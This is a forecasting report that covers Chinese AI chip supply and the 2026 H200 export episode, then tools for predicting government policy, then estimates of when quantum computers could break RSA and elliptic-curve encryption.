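Huawei's chips may also perform better than their H100e ratings suggest. DeepSeek released software for running models on the 950DT and reported 30% to 40% of the performance of Nvidia's B200, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*. The 950DT has only about 22% of the B200's rated arithmetic speed, but it has half the memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode. If all Huawei's chips exceeded their ratings by as much, its 2026 output would provide 5% to 7% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Epoch AI expected Huawei's chips to perform worse than their ratings suggest, because Huawei's software is less mature.

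DeepSeek's result covers only running models, and training them on Huawei's chips has been harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers failed to complete a run. Huawei says tests of training systems built with the 950DT have gone well, and it expects many Chinese developers to start using these systems in 2027.

Huawei's strongest argument is about whole systems. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed to link up to 8,192 chips, but the largest version Huawei has shown in public, in July 2026, had 1,024. At that size, the design needs another layer of switches, and beyond it, distant chips may have to share congested links. Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) describes a simulation in which a cluster of 100,000 chips used 2.75 times as much of its theoretical speed when built from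 4,000-chip systems as when built from eight-chip servers. The simulation did not compare the 4,000-chip systems with Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

Better systems get more work out of each chip but don't increase the supply of chips. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill only 39 full-size SuperPoDs.

In September 2026 Huawei brought its 960DT chip forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. This changes a widely quoted forecast by Epoch AI, which had expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. That figure matches the ratio between Nvidia's 35 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic and the 2 petaflops of Huawei's 950. The 960DT reaches 4 petaflops, which cuts the gap to about 9 times, and the 960PR's 8 petaflops would cut it to about 4 times.

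The earlier date is much weaker evidence of how many chips Huawei can make. As long as memory is the bottleneck, a chip that is twice as fast but uses two to three times the memory adds nothing to total computing power. According to a report described in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on South Korean memory, which export controls bar Huawei from buying. An early launch could therefore reflect access to foreign HBM more than progress at CXMT.

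Banks and market researchers can sound more optimistic because they forecast sales or market share. Morgan Stanley expects China's AI chip market to reach $67 billion by 2030, but rising prices can increase revenue even if output doesn't grow. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market would fall from 40% in 2025 to 8% in 2026, and TrendForce expects Chinese companies to take 90%.

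Chinese companies could reach 90% of China's AI chip market even if China obtained fewer chips overall. According to figures reported by Tom's Hardware, China acquired about 4 million AI chips in 2025, including about 1.64 million from companies other than Nvidia and AMD. TrendForce expects Chinese companies' shipments of high-end AI chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026. If that rate applied to all 1.64 million, they would ship about 3 million. If those chips made up 90% of the market, China would obtain about 3.3 million in total, or about 700,000 fewer than in 2025.

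## What do government plans and decisions allow one to predict?

Governments publish much of what they intend to do about AI. These plans indicate the general direction of policy fairly well, but they are a poor guide to individual decisions, such as whether a shipment of chips will clear customs. A national strategy usually contains four kinds of evidence (aims, funding, responsible agencies and deadlines), which deserve different weights.

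Stated aims deserve the least weight in a forecast, because officials can easily write them and quietly drop them. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, said that keeping advanced computing power from foreign adversaries was a matter of national security. Less than five months later, Trump let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China.

Government funding is better evidence of what will happen once the money has gone to an organization that can spend it. In May 2024, China set up the third phase of its chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan of registered capital, which raised the likelihood of new Chinese chip factories more than any statement about self-reliance could.

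The choice of agency to lead a policy shows who can speed it up or block it. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, which promotes AI across the economy, put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, in charge of coordination. A year later, the NDRC was deciding which companies could import Nvidia's H200 chips.

Deadlines matter mainly because they let outsiders keep score:

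| Plan | Dated commitment | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| China's AI development plan, July 2017 | A core AI industry worth over 400 billion yuan by 2025 | The industry ministry put it at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | AI devices and agents in use at a rate above 70% by 2027 | Not yet due |
| China's 15th five-year plan, March 2026 | Core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP by 2030 | Not yet due; by official figures China met the previous plan's target of 10% by 2025 |
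| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | A programme to export American AI systems, which an accompanying order required within 90 days | The Commerce Department announced it in October 2025, but began by asking for comments on how it should work |

Meeting a target can mean little when the government that set it also decides what counts, as China's does for the "core AI industry". China beat its 2017 target for that industry threefold and passed the trillion-yuan target for 2030 five years early. The AI Plus target is harder to judge because the policy doesn't define the rate it sets a target for. About 36.5% of China's population used generative AI in June 2025, according to the country's internet information centre, but the starting point could be much higher if every new phone with an AI assistant counts as an AI device. The American programme met its deadline only if announcing the programme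 was enough.

### How often does China meet its targets?

Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, is old enough to assess. In April 2024 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, compared more than 260 of the plan's targets with what Chinese industry had achieved and found that China had met over 86% of them. China had comfortably beaten its targets for electric vehicles and renewable energy. The targets it had missed included those for advanced chipmaking lithography machines and a long-haul airliner.

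This method gives every target the same weight, so a modest sales goal counts as much as a target for a lithography machine. A newspaper also has to rely on official and industry figures for many of the results. And meeting a target doesn't show that the plan was the cause, since officials may have chosen goals that companies would have reached anyway.

Semiconductors did much worse than average. The plan aimed for China to supply 70% of its own core components and basic materials by 2025, a figure that many analysts applied to chips. IC Insights, a market research firm, found that chips made in China covered 16.7% of the Chinese market in 2021, and forecast that this share would reach 21.2% in 2026.

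A forecaster could therefore start with a probability of about 85% that China will meet a target if it depends on making more of something Chinese companies already make well. The starting probability should be well under 50% if the target depends on equipment that foreign governments won't let China buy. Most of the targets that matter for AI chips are this harder kind, and the audit includes too few of them to give a precise rate.

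### Predicting change from the front page

Plans come out every few years, but priorities can shift in between. *Reading China* (Chan and Zhong, 2018) tries to detect such shifts from the People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party. Party leaders control what the newspaper prints and often use it to prepare the public for a policy before the government carries it out. The paper's Policy Change Index measures how surprising the newspaper's choice of front-page articles has become.

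They collected 1.9 million articles from 1946 to March 2019, of which 11.8% had run on the front page. For each quarter, they calculate the index as follows:

1. Take all the articles from the previous five years. Use 60% of them to train a neural network and 20% to tune it, and hold back the remaining 20% as a test.
2. Have the network predict whether each article ran on the front page. It processes the text word by word and also uses simple facts such as the article's length and the number of articles published that day.
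3. Score its predictions on the articles held back.
4. Score its predictions on articles from the new quarter, which it has never processed.
5. Subtract one score from the other and ignore the sign.

A simple percentage of correct answers would be a bad score, because a model that never chose the front page would be right 88% of the time. Chan and Zhong use the F1 score instead, which combines precision (the share of predicted front-page articles that really ran there) with recall (the share of real front-page articles that the model found):

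F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the model has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66 on the held-out articles, which gives an F1 score of 0.70. If precision falls to 0.60 and recall to 0.50 in the new quarter, the F1 score falls to 0.55 and the index is about 0.16. An index near zero means that the old pattern still holds.

A fall in the score suggests that the newspaper's priorities have changed. The score fell in early 2004, after a decade of market reform, when articles about rural support and social safety nets began to appear on the front page instead of the inside pages, where the model predicted they would be. In October 2005, the government launched social policies under the slogan "Socialist Harmonious Society".

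A rise in the score can also signal change, so the index treats rises and falls alike. Between 1988 and 1992, reformers and conservatives competed inside the party, so pro-reform articles appeared on the front page only on some days, and the model did poorly. In the first quarter of 1993, pro-reform articles appeared there consistently, and the model's score jumped.

The index gives only the timing of a change. To find out what was changing, Chan and Zhong sampled articles that the model had got wrong, 75 at a time in the 1993 case, and sorted them by topic themselves.

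#### The test record

Chan and Zhong compared the index with seven major policy changes that historians broadly agree on. It rose months ahead of four: the Great Leap Forward in 1958, the reforms of 1978, the faster reforms of 1993 and the slowdown after 2004. It gave no advance warning of the Cultural Revolution in 1966 or the stimulus package of 2008, and it missed the seventh, the 1989 crackdown and the pause in reform that followed, altogether. Chan and Zhong report no major false alarms.

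This record is weaker evidence than it looks because nearly all of it was compiled after the events. Chan and Zhong did not set in advance how high the index had to rise to count as a warning. They chose the five-year window after trying others, although a ten-year window gives similar results. They also represented words with a model trained on the newspaper up to 2017, so the index for 1958 partly reflects later usage.

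The 1993 success is also debatable. The index rose before the government published its detailed reform programme in November 1993. But a party congress had already adopted the "socialist market economy" as China's goal in October 1992, so anyone who followed the congress knew the direction of reform before the index moved.

The best evidence is a forecast made before the outcome was known. In April 2019, during the trade war, Chan and Zhong concluded from the latest rise in the Policy Change Index that China was unlikely to make credible commitments to shrink its state sector or give up industrial policy. *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves* (Zhong, 2024) reports that the talks broke down two weeks after the index had pointed to no substantial concessions. The deal signed in January 2020 included promises on intellectual property but left industrial subsidies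 largely alone, so the forecast was mostly right. This is a single case, though, and many China specialists expected the same outcome without using a neural network.

The causes of the misses matter more for AI than their number. Mao kept the start of the Cultural Revolution secret, the 2008 stimulus was a response to a sudden shock, and the party did not want to discuss 1989. Decisions about chip imports can be both sudden and secret. The index can also rise for reasons unrelated to policy, as it did when the newspaper began printing weather forecasts on its front page. Anyone who wants to update the index can download the code from the Policy Change Index project, but has to obtain the newspaper's archive separately.

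### What policy databases record

Databases of policy documents give more detail than a single index. The OECD's database covers more than 1,000 AI policies from some 70 countries, and lists budgets and responsible agencies where governments supply them. It is useful for finding out which countries have a strategy. But governments provide much of the information themselves and have little reason to report that a programme has stalled.

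AGORA, a database from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, holds the texts of laws, regulations and standards that deal directly with AI, sorted by theme. Its coverage is deepest for the United States. It excludes general customs or electricity rules that don't address AI, even though these can affect AI just as much.

Researchers can also use large collections of documents to measure how often policy changes direction. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) describes a program that compares pairs of Chinese policy directives and classifies the later one as broadening, narrowing or reversing the earlier one. Among AI policies issued under Xi Jinping up to 2024, it found 1,147 expansions, 86 restrictions and 18 reversals. The base rate for an expansion is therefore about 92% when a new AI directive changes an existing policy.

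Most changes came from the central government. The program found a change of direction in 9.7% of national pairs but only 1.6% of provincial ones, so analysts with little time should read Beijing's documents first. Provincial rates ranged from 0.5% in Jilin to 15.5% in Anhui. In a check on newer documents, eight of ten sampled judgments were correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 50% to 96%.

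All these tools need a published document. But in January 2026, Beijing conveyed its most important decision about American AI chips to companies in meetings and to customs agents through private instructions. For months, outsiders knew of it only through journalists.

### The H200 episode

The US side of the H200 decision was easy to follow. Trump approved the exports in December 2025, and the Commerce Department published its rule on 15 January 2026. The rule capped exports at half the quantity shipped to US customers and required each chip to pass through the United States for independent testing and a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express. IFP estimated that the cap would allow exports of 787,000 to one million H200s. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million.

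Erich Grunewald, co-author of the CNAS smuggling estimate, then forecast that China would add computing power equivalent to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. Grunewald expected legal H200 imports to supply about 60% of this and Huawei's domestic production about 25%, with the rest coming from smuggled chips and from Ascends made illegally abroad. A B300 equals about 2.4 H100e, so the forecast implied legal imports of roughly 460,000 H200s.

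No licensed chips had shipped by 11 May, according to *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026), a Russian report on data from a US congressional committee. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero". The two governments' conditions conflicted. Tom's Hardware reported that Washington required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

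Beijing later made small exceptions. Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported that the US official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had shipped. By August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each. Goel reports in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that Chinese regulators wanted leading developers to be able to keep training advanced models. Most of those developers still relied on Nvidia for training. Companies could also use H200s in Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border, but the city has little spare data-centre space or power.

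#### How many chips did China get?

By November 2026, anyone asking how many H200s China had bought could choose among very different numbers:

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Requested in licence applications, December 2025 to May 2026 | over 3.4 million, including AMD's |
| Licensed by Washington in that period | 879,868, including AMD's |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
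| Sold by Nvidia in the quarter to 25 October | at most about 89,000 |
| Received by each of several large companies on the mainland | about 10,000 |

The licence figures come from the same committee, and *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) also describes its data. The sales figure is the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products that Nvidia sold to China that quarter, divided by the H200's reported price to Chinese buyers of about $27,000. The true number is lower if servers or other Hopper chips made up part of the revenue. At the same price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $16 billion, so Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of them.

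IFP's estimate of what the rule would permit was good, since the US government licensed a number within the estimated range. As a forecast of deliveries, the same estimate would have been at least ten times too high.

Weak demand can't explain the difference. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

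Nvidia gave no reason for ending its licensed shipments to China in November. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* connects the decision with the scrutiny that followed Huang's departure over a relationship with a woman suspected of spying for China. In little more than a year, both governments and Nvidia had all stopped the trade at some point.

#### Two errors in the forecast

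Grunewald's forecast was wrong about Chinese production as well as imports. The 25% share for Huawei equals about 190,000 H100e, less than a quarter of the 880,000 that Epoch AI later projected. Chinese companies together would make about 1.1 million. Even if all 460,000 H200s had arrived, they would have supplied a little over a quarter of China's new computing power, well short of 60%.

The two errors partly cancel in the total. With Epoch AI's figure for domestic production, Grunewald's allowance for smuggling and fewer than 100,000 H200s, China would gain the equivalent of about 540,000 B300s. This is inside the 90% interval, so a forecaster scored only on the total would have looked well calibrated.

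A single central estimate was also an awkward way to describe a decision that could go one of two ways. Suppose there was a 25% chance that Beijing would admit 500,000 chips and a 75% chance that it would admit 50,000. The average is 162,500, which would not occur in either case. A separate forecast for each possible decision, with the probability of that decision, would have been more informative.

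#### Which signals came in time?

Several warnings were public before the American rule took effect:

- August 2025: Washington had allowed sales of the weaker H20, but Beijing told companies to stop buying it. About 700,000 chips sat idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.
- December 2025: Chinese officials held emergency meetings about the H200 and considered making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each one. They had approved no purchases, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).
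- 8 January 2026: Beijing had reportedly told technology companies to pause their orders, as the headline of Nusca (2026), in *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*, put it.
- 13 January: officials were limiting purchases to special cases such as university laboratories, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).
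- 14 January: customs authorities had told their agents that the H200 was not permitted. One source called it "basically a ban for now", in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*.

The customs instruction was the strongest of these, because customs officers physically stop shipments. The H20 ban should have counted for a lot too. Beijing had also banned the RTX 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip, so it had blocked both chips that Washington was then willing to let Nvidia sell. A common rule for very small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives a one in four (25%) chance that the next chip would get in freely.

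IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) made a reasonable case for a higher number. It mentioned both bans but still predicted large purchases, because no Chinese chip could match the H200 and Beijing had not yet restricted it. The H200 was also about six times as powerful as the H20. Beijing did make the kind of exceptions this reasoning implied, but they were smaller than the paper predicted.

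ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the debate inside China, describes a widespread fear that buying Nvidia's H200 chips would make the country's AI industry depend on a supply that Washington could cut off at will. More generous American export licences would do little to remove that fear.

Some later signals were misleading. Nvidia stopped making H200s for China in early March while it waited for Beijing's approval. In mid-March, Huang said production would restart because the company had secured Chinese approvals, but two months later nothing had shipped. In August, when reports of an opening multiplied, *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still called successful shipments highly uncertain, based on TrendForce's own supply-chain checks. Reports of chips crossing the border deserved more weight than Nvidia's statements about its approvals.

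The same problem came up again in October 2026, when Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. Beijing has so far blocked or tightly rationed all three such chips, and by the same rule the chance that these cards will enter China freely is about 20%. An analyst should raise that estimate if customs records show large deliveries, but not because orders grow.

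## When could a quantum computer break today's encryption?

Nobody can build a large quantum computer as quickly as a government can reverse its chip policy. Analysts can follow much of the progress in published research, which covers both the machine an attacker would need and the machines that exist. One detailed forecast puts the first successful attack at around 2030, and another puts it at around 2032. But experts disagree widely. In the latest survey, about a quarter put the chance of a machine capable of such an attack within ten years at 5% or less.

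AI companies use the encryption at risk to secure connections and sign software. It also protects administrators' access to cloud servers, as Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues note in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026). An attacker who broke it could read customers' data or log in as an administrator and copy a model's weights. Stored files are safer because they usually rely on symmetric encryption, which uses a single secret key and resists quantum attack, according to EFF's *Yikes, Encryption's Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026). But computers often agree on that key using public-key methods, which are vulnerable.

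In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda (2026) worries most about hardware attestation, which lets a chip prove what software it is running. Valsorda had heard of no progress in replacing the vulnerable keys built into these chips. The location checks that Grunewald and Fist propose for AI chips would probably need similar keys.

### How the attack works

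An RSA public key contains a large number, N, which is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could find them:

1. Choose a number g and divide its successive powers by N, keeping only the remainders.
2. Find the period, which is the number of steps after which the remainders repeat.
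3. Raise g to half the period. The numbers just below and just above the result usually each share a factor with N. If they don't, start again with another g.

For N = 15 and g = 7, dividing successive powers of g by N leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 4. Half the period is 2, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5.

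Ordinary computers can't find the period in a reasonable time when N has 2,048 bits, as in the common RSA-2048. A quantum computer's qubits can hold a combination of many values, so it can compute the remainders for a huge number of powers at once. Reading the result directly would give only one remainder at random, so Shor's algorithm first makes the possibilities interfere, which mostly cancels out those that don't fit the period. A similar search for a repeating pattern reveals the private key in elliptic-curve cryptography.

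### Why one reliable qubit takes hundreds

Physical qubits make far too many errors for a calculation this long. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) assumes one error per 1,000 operations, but the attack needs 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, the basic operations that use most of its computing resources. Error correction solves this by spreading one logical qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly measures whether neighbouring qubits agree, which exposes errors without revealing the data.

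Gidney's design uses the surface code, an error-correcting code for a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its nearest neighbours. It needs about 900,000 physical qubits:

- 1,280 idle logical qubits, at 430 physical qubits each: 550,400
- 131 active logical qubits, at 1,352 each: 177,112
- Workspace the size of 126 logical qubits, at 1,352 each, mainly for preparing the special states that Toffoli gates consume: 170,352

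Each run takes about 12 hours. The attack needs about nine runs, or five days with an allowance for failures.

### How large a machine would an attacker need?

Forecasters estimate when the available quantum computers will be as large as the one needed to break today's encryption. The required size has fallen even without better hardware. Researchers estimated in 2012 that breaking RSA-2048 would take a billion physical qubits, according to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, lowered the estimate to 20 million by combining improvements to the algorithm and its arithmetic.

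Gidney's 2025 estimate of under a million qubits relied on a method, found by three French researchers, for computing an approximate answer in small pieces, so the machine never has to hold the full 2,048-bit result. Their version needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, which Gidney cut to 6.5 billion. Gidney also stored idle qubits three times as densely and prepared the states for Toffoli gates in less space.

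In February 2026 the Australian startup Iceberg Quantum replaced the surface code with quantum low-density parity-check (QLDPC) codes, which store many logical qubits in one block. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this brings the requirement below 100,000 qubits. The next month Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography in minutes. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so the attack needs only 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates.

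Two other designs use different hardware. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use individual atoms that lasers can move around. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) relies on superconducting qubits that suppress one of the two main kinds of error. Multiplying each machine's size by its running time gives a rough measure of the total work:

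| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million |
| Gidney, May 2025 | RSA-2048 | 900,000 | 5 days | 4.5 million |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | about a month | 3 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | 6,000–8,000 |
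| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | about 10 days | 260,000 |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 71,000 |

Between 2019 and February 2026, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell 200-fold, but the number of qubit-days (qubits multiplied by days of running time) only halved. Most of the reduction in qubits came from letting the computation run longer. That helps an attacker who can wait, but the machine has to work without interruption for days or weeks.

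The designs also need different hardware. The 2019 and 2025 estimates assume only a flat grid with four connections per qubit. Pinnacle needs ten connections per qubit, some of them crossing, and Babbush and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown an efficient way to process its error signals. They think a simpler machine with half a million qubits would probably be easier to build. The cat-qubit estimate doubles to about 45,000 qubits under less favourable assumptions.

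Speed matters just as much. Pinnacle's headline figure assumes that one round of error correction takes a microsecond. At a millisecond, which is more typical of atom-based machines, Webster and colleagues estimate that the computer would need 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month. Cain and colleagues also assume a millisecond per round but estimate that 102,000 atoms could break RSA-2048 in 97 days, because their codes pack logical qubits far more densely. Their smallest machines, with 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, would take years.

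The estimated resources needed to break RSA-2048 were still falling in November 2026. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used a search guided by language models to find attack circuits with fewer than a billion Toffoli gates. Using fewer gates shortens the attack but doesn't necessarily allow it to run on a smaller quantum computer.

Some analysts extrapolate this curve. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), for example, fits an exponential to it. The requirement fell from a billion qubits in 2012 to a million in 2025, halving about every 1.3 years. At that rate, it would be about 70,000 by mid-2030. But Gidney saw no way to cut the 2025 figure another tenfold without changing the hardware assumptions, so the extrapolation depends on hardware that engineers have yet to demonstrate.

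### How large are today's machines?

The largest quantum computers had about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits in June 2026, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), which also reports demonstrations of up to 96 logical qubits. Breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would take 1,200 logical qubits that are far more reliable than these. The American company Quantinuum made 48 logical qubits from 98 physical ones, about two each, while Gidney's design uses hundreds for each. Physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but have computed with error correction on at most about 500.

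Error rates are closer to the target than qubit counts are. Google said in 2025 that the assumed rate of one error per 1,000 operations was only slightly better than its own machines achieved. But small differences compound as the error-correcting code gets larger. On Willow, Google's 105-qubit chip, each step up in code size cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. Going from the largest code tested on Willow to the one in Gidney's design takes nine more steps. The logical error rate would fall about 900-fold at a factor of 2.14 per step, but a billionfold at a factor of ten.

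Company roadmaps have a mixed record. IBM said in 2020 that it would build a 1,121-qubit chip in 2023, and it did. In 2022 it announced a system with more than 4,000 qubits for 2025, but in 2026 the largest machines were still about the size of the 2023 chip. IBM had meanwhile focused more on reducing errors. Several of Iceberg Quantum's hardware partners have projected machines with around 100,000 qubits within three to five years, according to The Quantum Insider's *Q-Day Just Got Closer*. To reach that size, the largest machines would have to double their qubit count every six to nine months.

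IBM now plans to have 200 logical qubits in 2029 and 2,000 in 2033. If the number grew by the same percentage each year, it would pass 1,200 in 2032. This estimate, the simplest version of the two-curve method, assumes that IBM meets its schedule, that its qubits are reliable enough for tens of millions of gates and that the requirement of 1,200 falls no further.

### What do forecasters and experts expect?

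Shaw, the chief analyst of the research firm GQI, reached the same year with a more detailed method. In April 2026 Shaw put the most likely date for breaking 256-bit elliptic curves at 2032, with a reasonable worst case of 2029. The security consultant Marin Ivezic had for years forecast that RSA-2048 would be broken in 2032, but moved the date to 2030, give or take two years, in *Q-Day Revisited* (2025). One reason was Oxford University's record-low error rate for operations on single qubits, but error correction also needs operations on pairs of qubits, which are much more error-prone.

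The best-known survey comes from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation. Each year it asks experts how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number within 24 hours. In Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 26 experts on average put the probability at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within 15.

These ranges are not confidence intervals. Experts choose from bands such as 30% to 70%, and the report averages the bottoms of the chosen bands for the lower figure and the tops for the higher one. The individual answers were much further apart:

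| Chance within ten years | Experts |
|---|---|
| Above 70% | 6 |
| 30% to 70% | 7 |
| 5% to 30% | 6 |
| 5% or less | 7 |

The previous survey put the ten-year probability at 19% to 34% (Mosca and Piani, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). Ivezic's review, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), warns that with so few respondents, two or three people changing their minds could move the average a lot. This is partly right, but each expert who moves from the 5–30% band to the 30–70% band raises the upper average by only about 1.5 points, so it would take about ten such moves to raise it from 34% to 49%. The group also shrank from 32 experts to 26, and the change in membership could explain part of the rise.

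The survey may also understate the threat. It doesn't count a machine that needs five days, as Gidney's design does, and it doesn't cover elliptic-curve cryptography, which is easier to break. The experts also answered before the estimates of February and March 2026 were published. On the other hand, Mosca runs evolutionQ, which sells protection against quantum attacks, as Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses. The US Government Accountability Office is less alarmed. It reported in 2026 that experts think a quantum computer is unlikely to break today's encryption within ten years, according to The National's *US failure to prepare for rise of quantum computers could be 'catastrophic'* (2026).

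### Mosca's inequality

Attackers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have a quantum computer, so a company may need to act long before one exists. Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. An organisation has a problem if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years its data must stay secret, y is the number of years it needs to replace its encryption, and z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break it.

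Suppose an AI company has to keep its customers' conversations secret for five years (x) and needs ten years to migrate to quantum-resistant encryption (y). Past changes of encryption took 10 to 15 years, according to the US standards agency NIST in The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption* (2026). If a quantum computer that can break today's encryption arrives in ten years (z), x + y exceeds z by five years. Any conversation an attacker recorded in the five years before the computer arrived would become readable while it still had to be secret.

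Nobody knows z, but the survey gives probabilities for it. The company's data will be exposed if the machine arrives within 15 years, which the experts consider 51% to 70% likely. If the company migrated in five years, x + y would fall to ten years and the probability would fall to between 28% and 49%. Migrating in five years is realistic for some systems. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, says 73% of human traffic on its network already uses post-quantum encryption.

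Digital signatures don't keep data secret, so x is zero. But an organisation that still accepts signatures made with the old algorithms when a quantum computer can break them could install a forged software update.

### Deadlines are not forecasts

Google announced in March 2026 that it would finish moving to post-quantum cryptography by 2029. The announcement, *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, gave no date for a code-breaking machine, but much of the coverage did. Ars Technica's *Google bumps up Q Day deadline to 2029* (2026) used the popular name for the day encryption breaks in its headline, although the article correctly described a deadline for preparation. devtake's *Google just moved 'Q-Day' to 2029* said Google's security team expected that such machines could arrive by 2029.

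An organisation's deadline depends on how much risk it will accept as well as when it expects the threat. A company that thought a quantum computer able to break today's encryption would most likely arrive in 2035, but saw a 5% chance of one by 2030, could sensibly set a deadline of 2029. Gidney supported NIST's proposed dates of 2030 and 2035 without expecting a large enough machine by 2030. Google's date is still some evidence of when the threat might arrive, because the company builds quantum computers and may know more than it publishes. Cloudflare inferred from Google's decision to prioritise signatures over stored secrets that Google was worried about an attack as early as 2030.

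Governments had set a range of dates before December 2026:

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | New US national security systems must resist quantum attack |
| End of 2030 | EU operators of critical infrastructure finish migrating |
| After 2030 | NIST's draft discourages RSA and elliptic curves, and forbids them after 2035 |
| 2031 | The US National Security Agency completes its move |
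| End of 2031 | Canada's federal departments finish their high-priority systems |
| 2035 | Other US agencies complete their move |

US agencies are behind in moving to quantum-resistant encryption. None of 24 agencies had finished, and only one was on course for a 2030 target, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka mevcut şifreleme sistemlerini tehdit ediyor*, a Turkish news report. In December, officials called for faster action after AI companies reported finding weaknesses in encryption.

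### The sceptics' case

There may be little time between the first impressive result and a real attack. Sceptics point out that physicists have promised useful quantum computers in ten years' time for decades, and that existing machines struggle to factor even tiny numbers. But error correction has to work on a large scale before the method is useful at all, and after that, larger numbers are only moderately harder. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Valsorda quotes, compares asking when a machine will factor 35 to asking the Manhattan Project in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion. In Gidney's estimates, going from a 1,024-bit number to a 2,048-bit one takes less than twice as many logical qubits and about six times as many gates.

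There is little doubt that the algorithm itself works. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that about 6,190 logical qubits and 8.1 billion Toffoli gates are enough to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number with a probability of at least two-thirds. Babbush and colleagues kept their circuits secret but published a cryptographic proof that others can check without seeing the circuits.

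The sceptics have a stronger case about the hardware, because neither proof shows that anyone can build it. The lowest qubit counts come from designs that require more of each qubit, and engineers have tested those designs' components only separately and at small scale. A forecaster should therefore give the 10,000-qubit and 100,000-qubit designs less weight than their headlines suggest.

Valsorda replies that defenders have to migrate unless they can be almost certain that no quantum computer will be able to break today's encryption by 2030. Valsorda doesn't see how a non-expert could put the chance below 1% when some experts take it seriously. This is a good argument for migrating early, but it doesn't show that 2030 is the most likely date.

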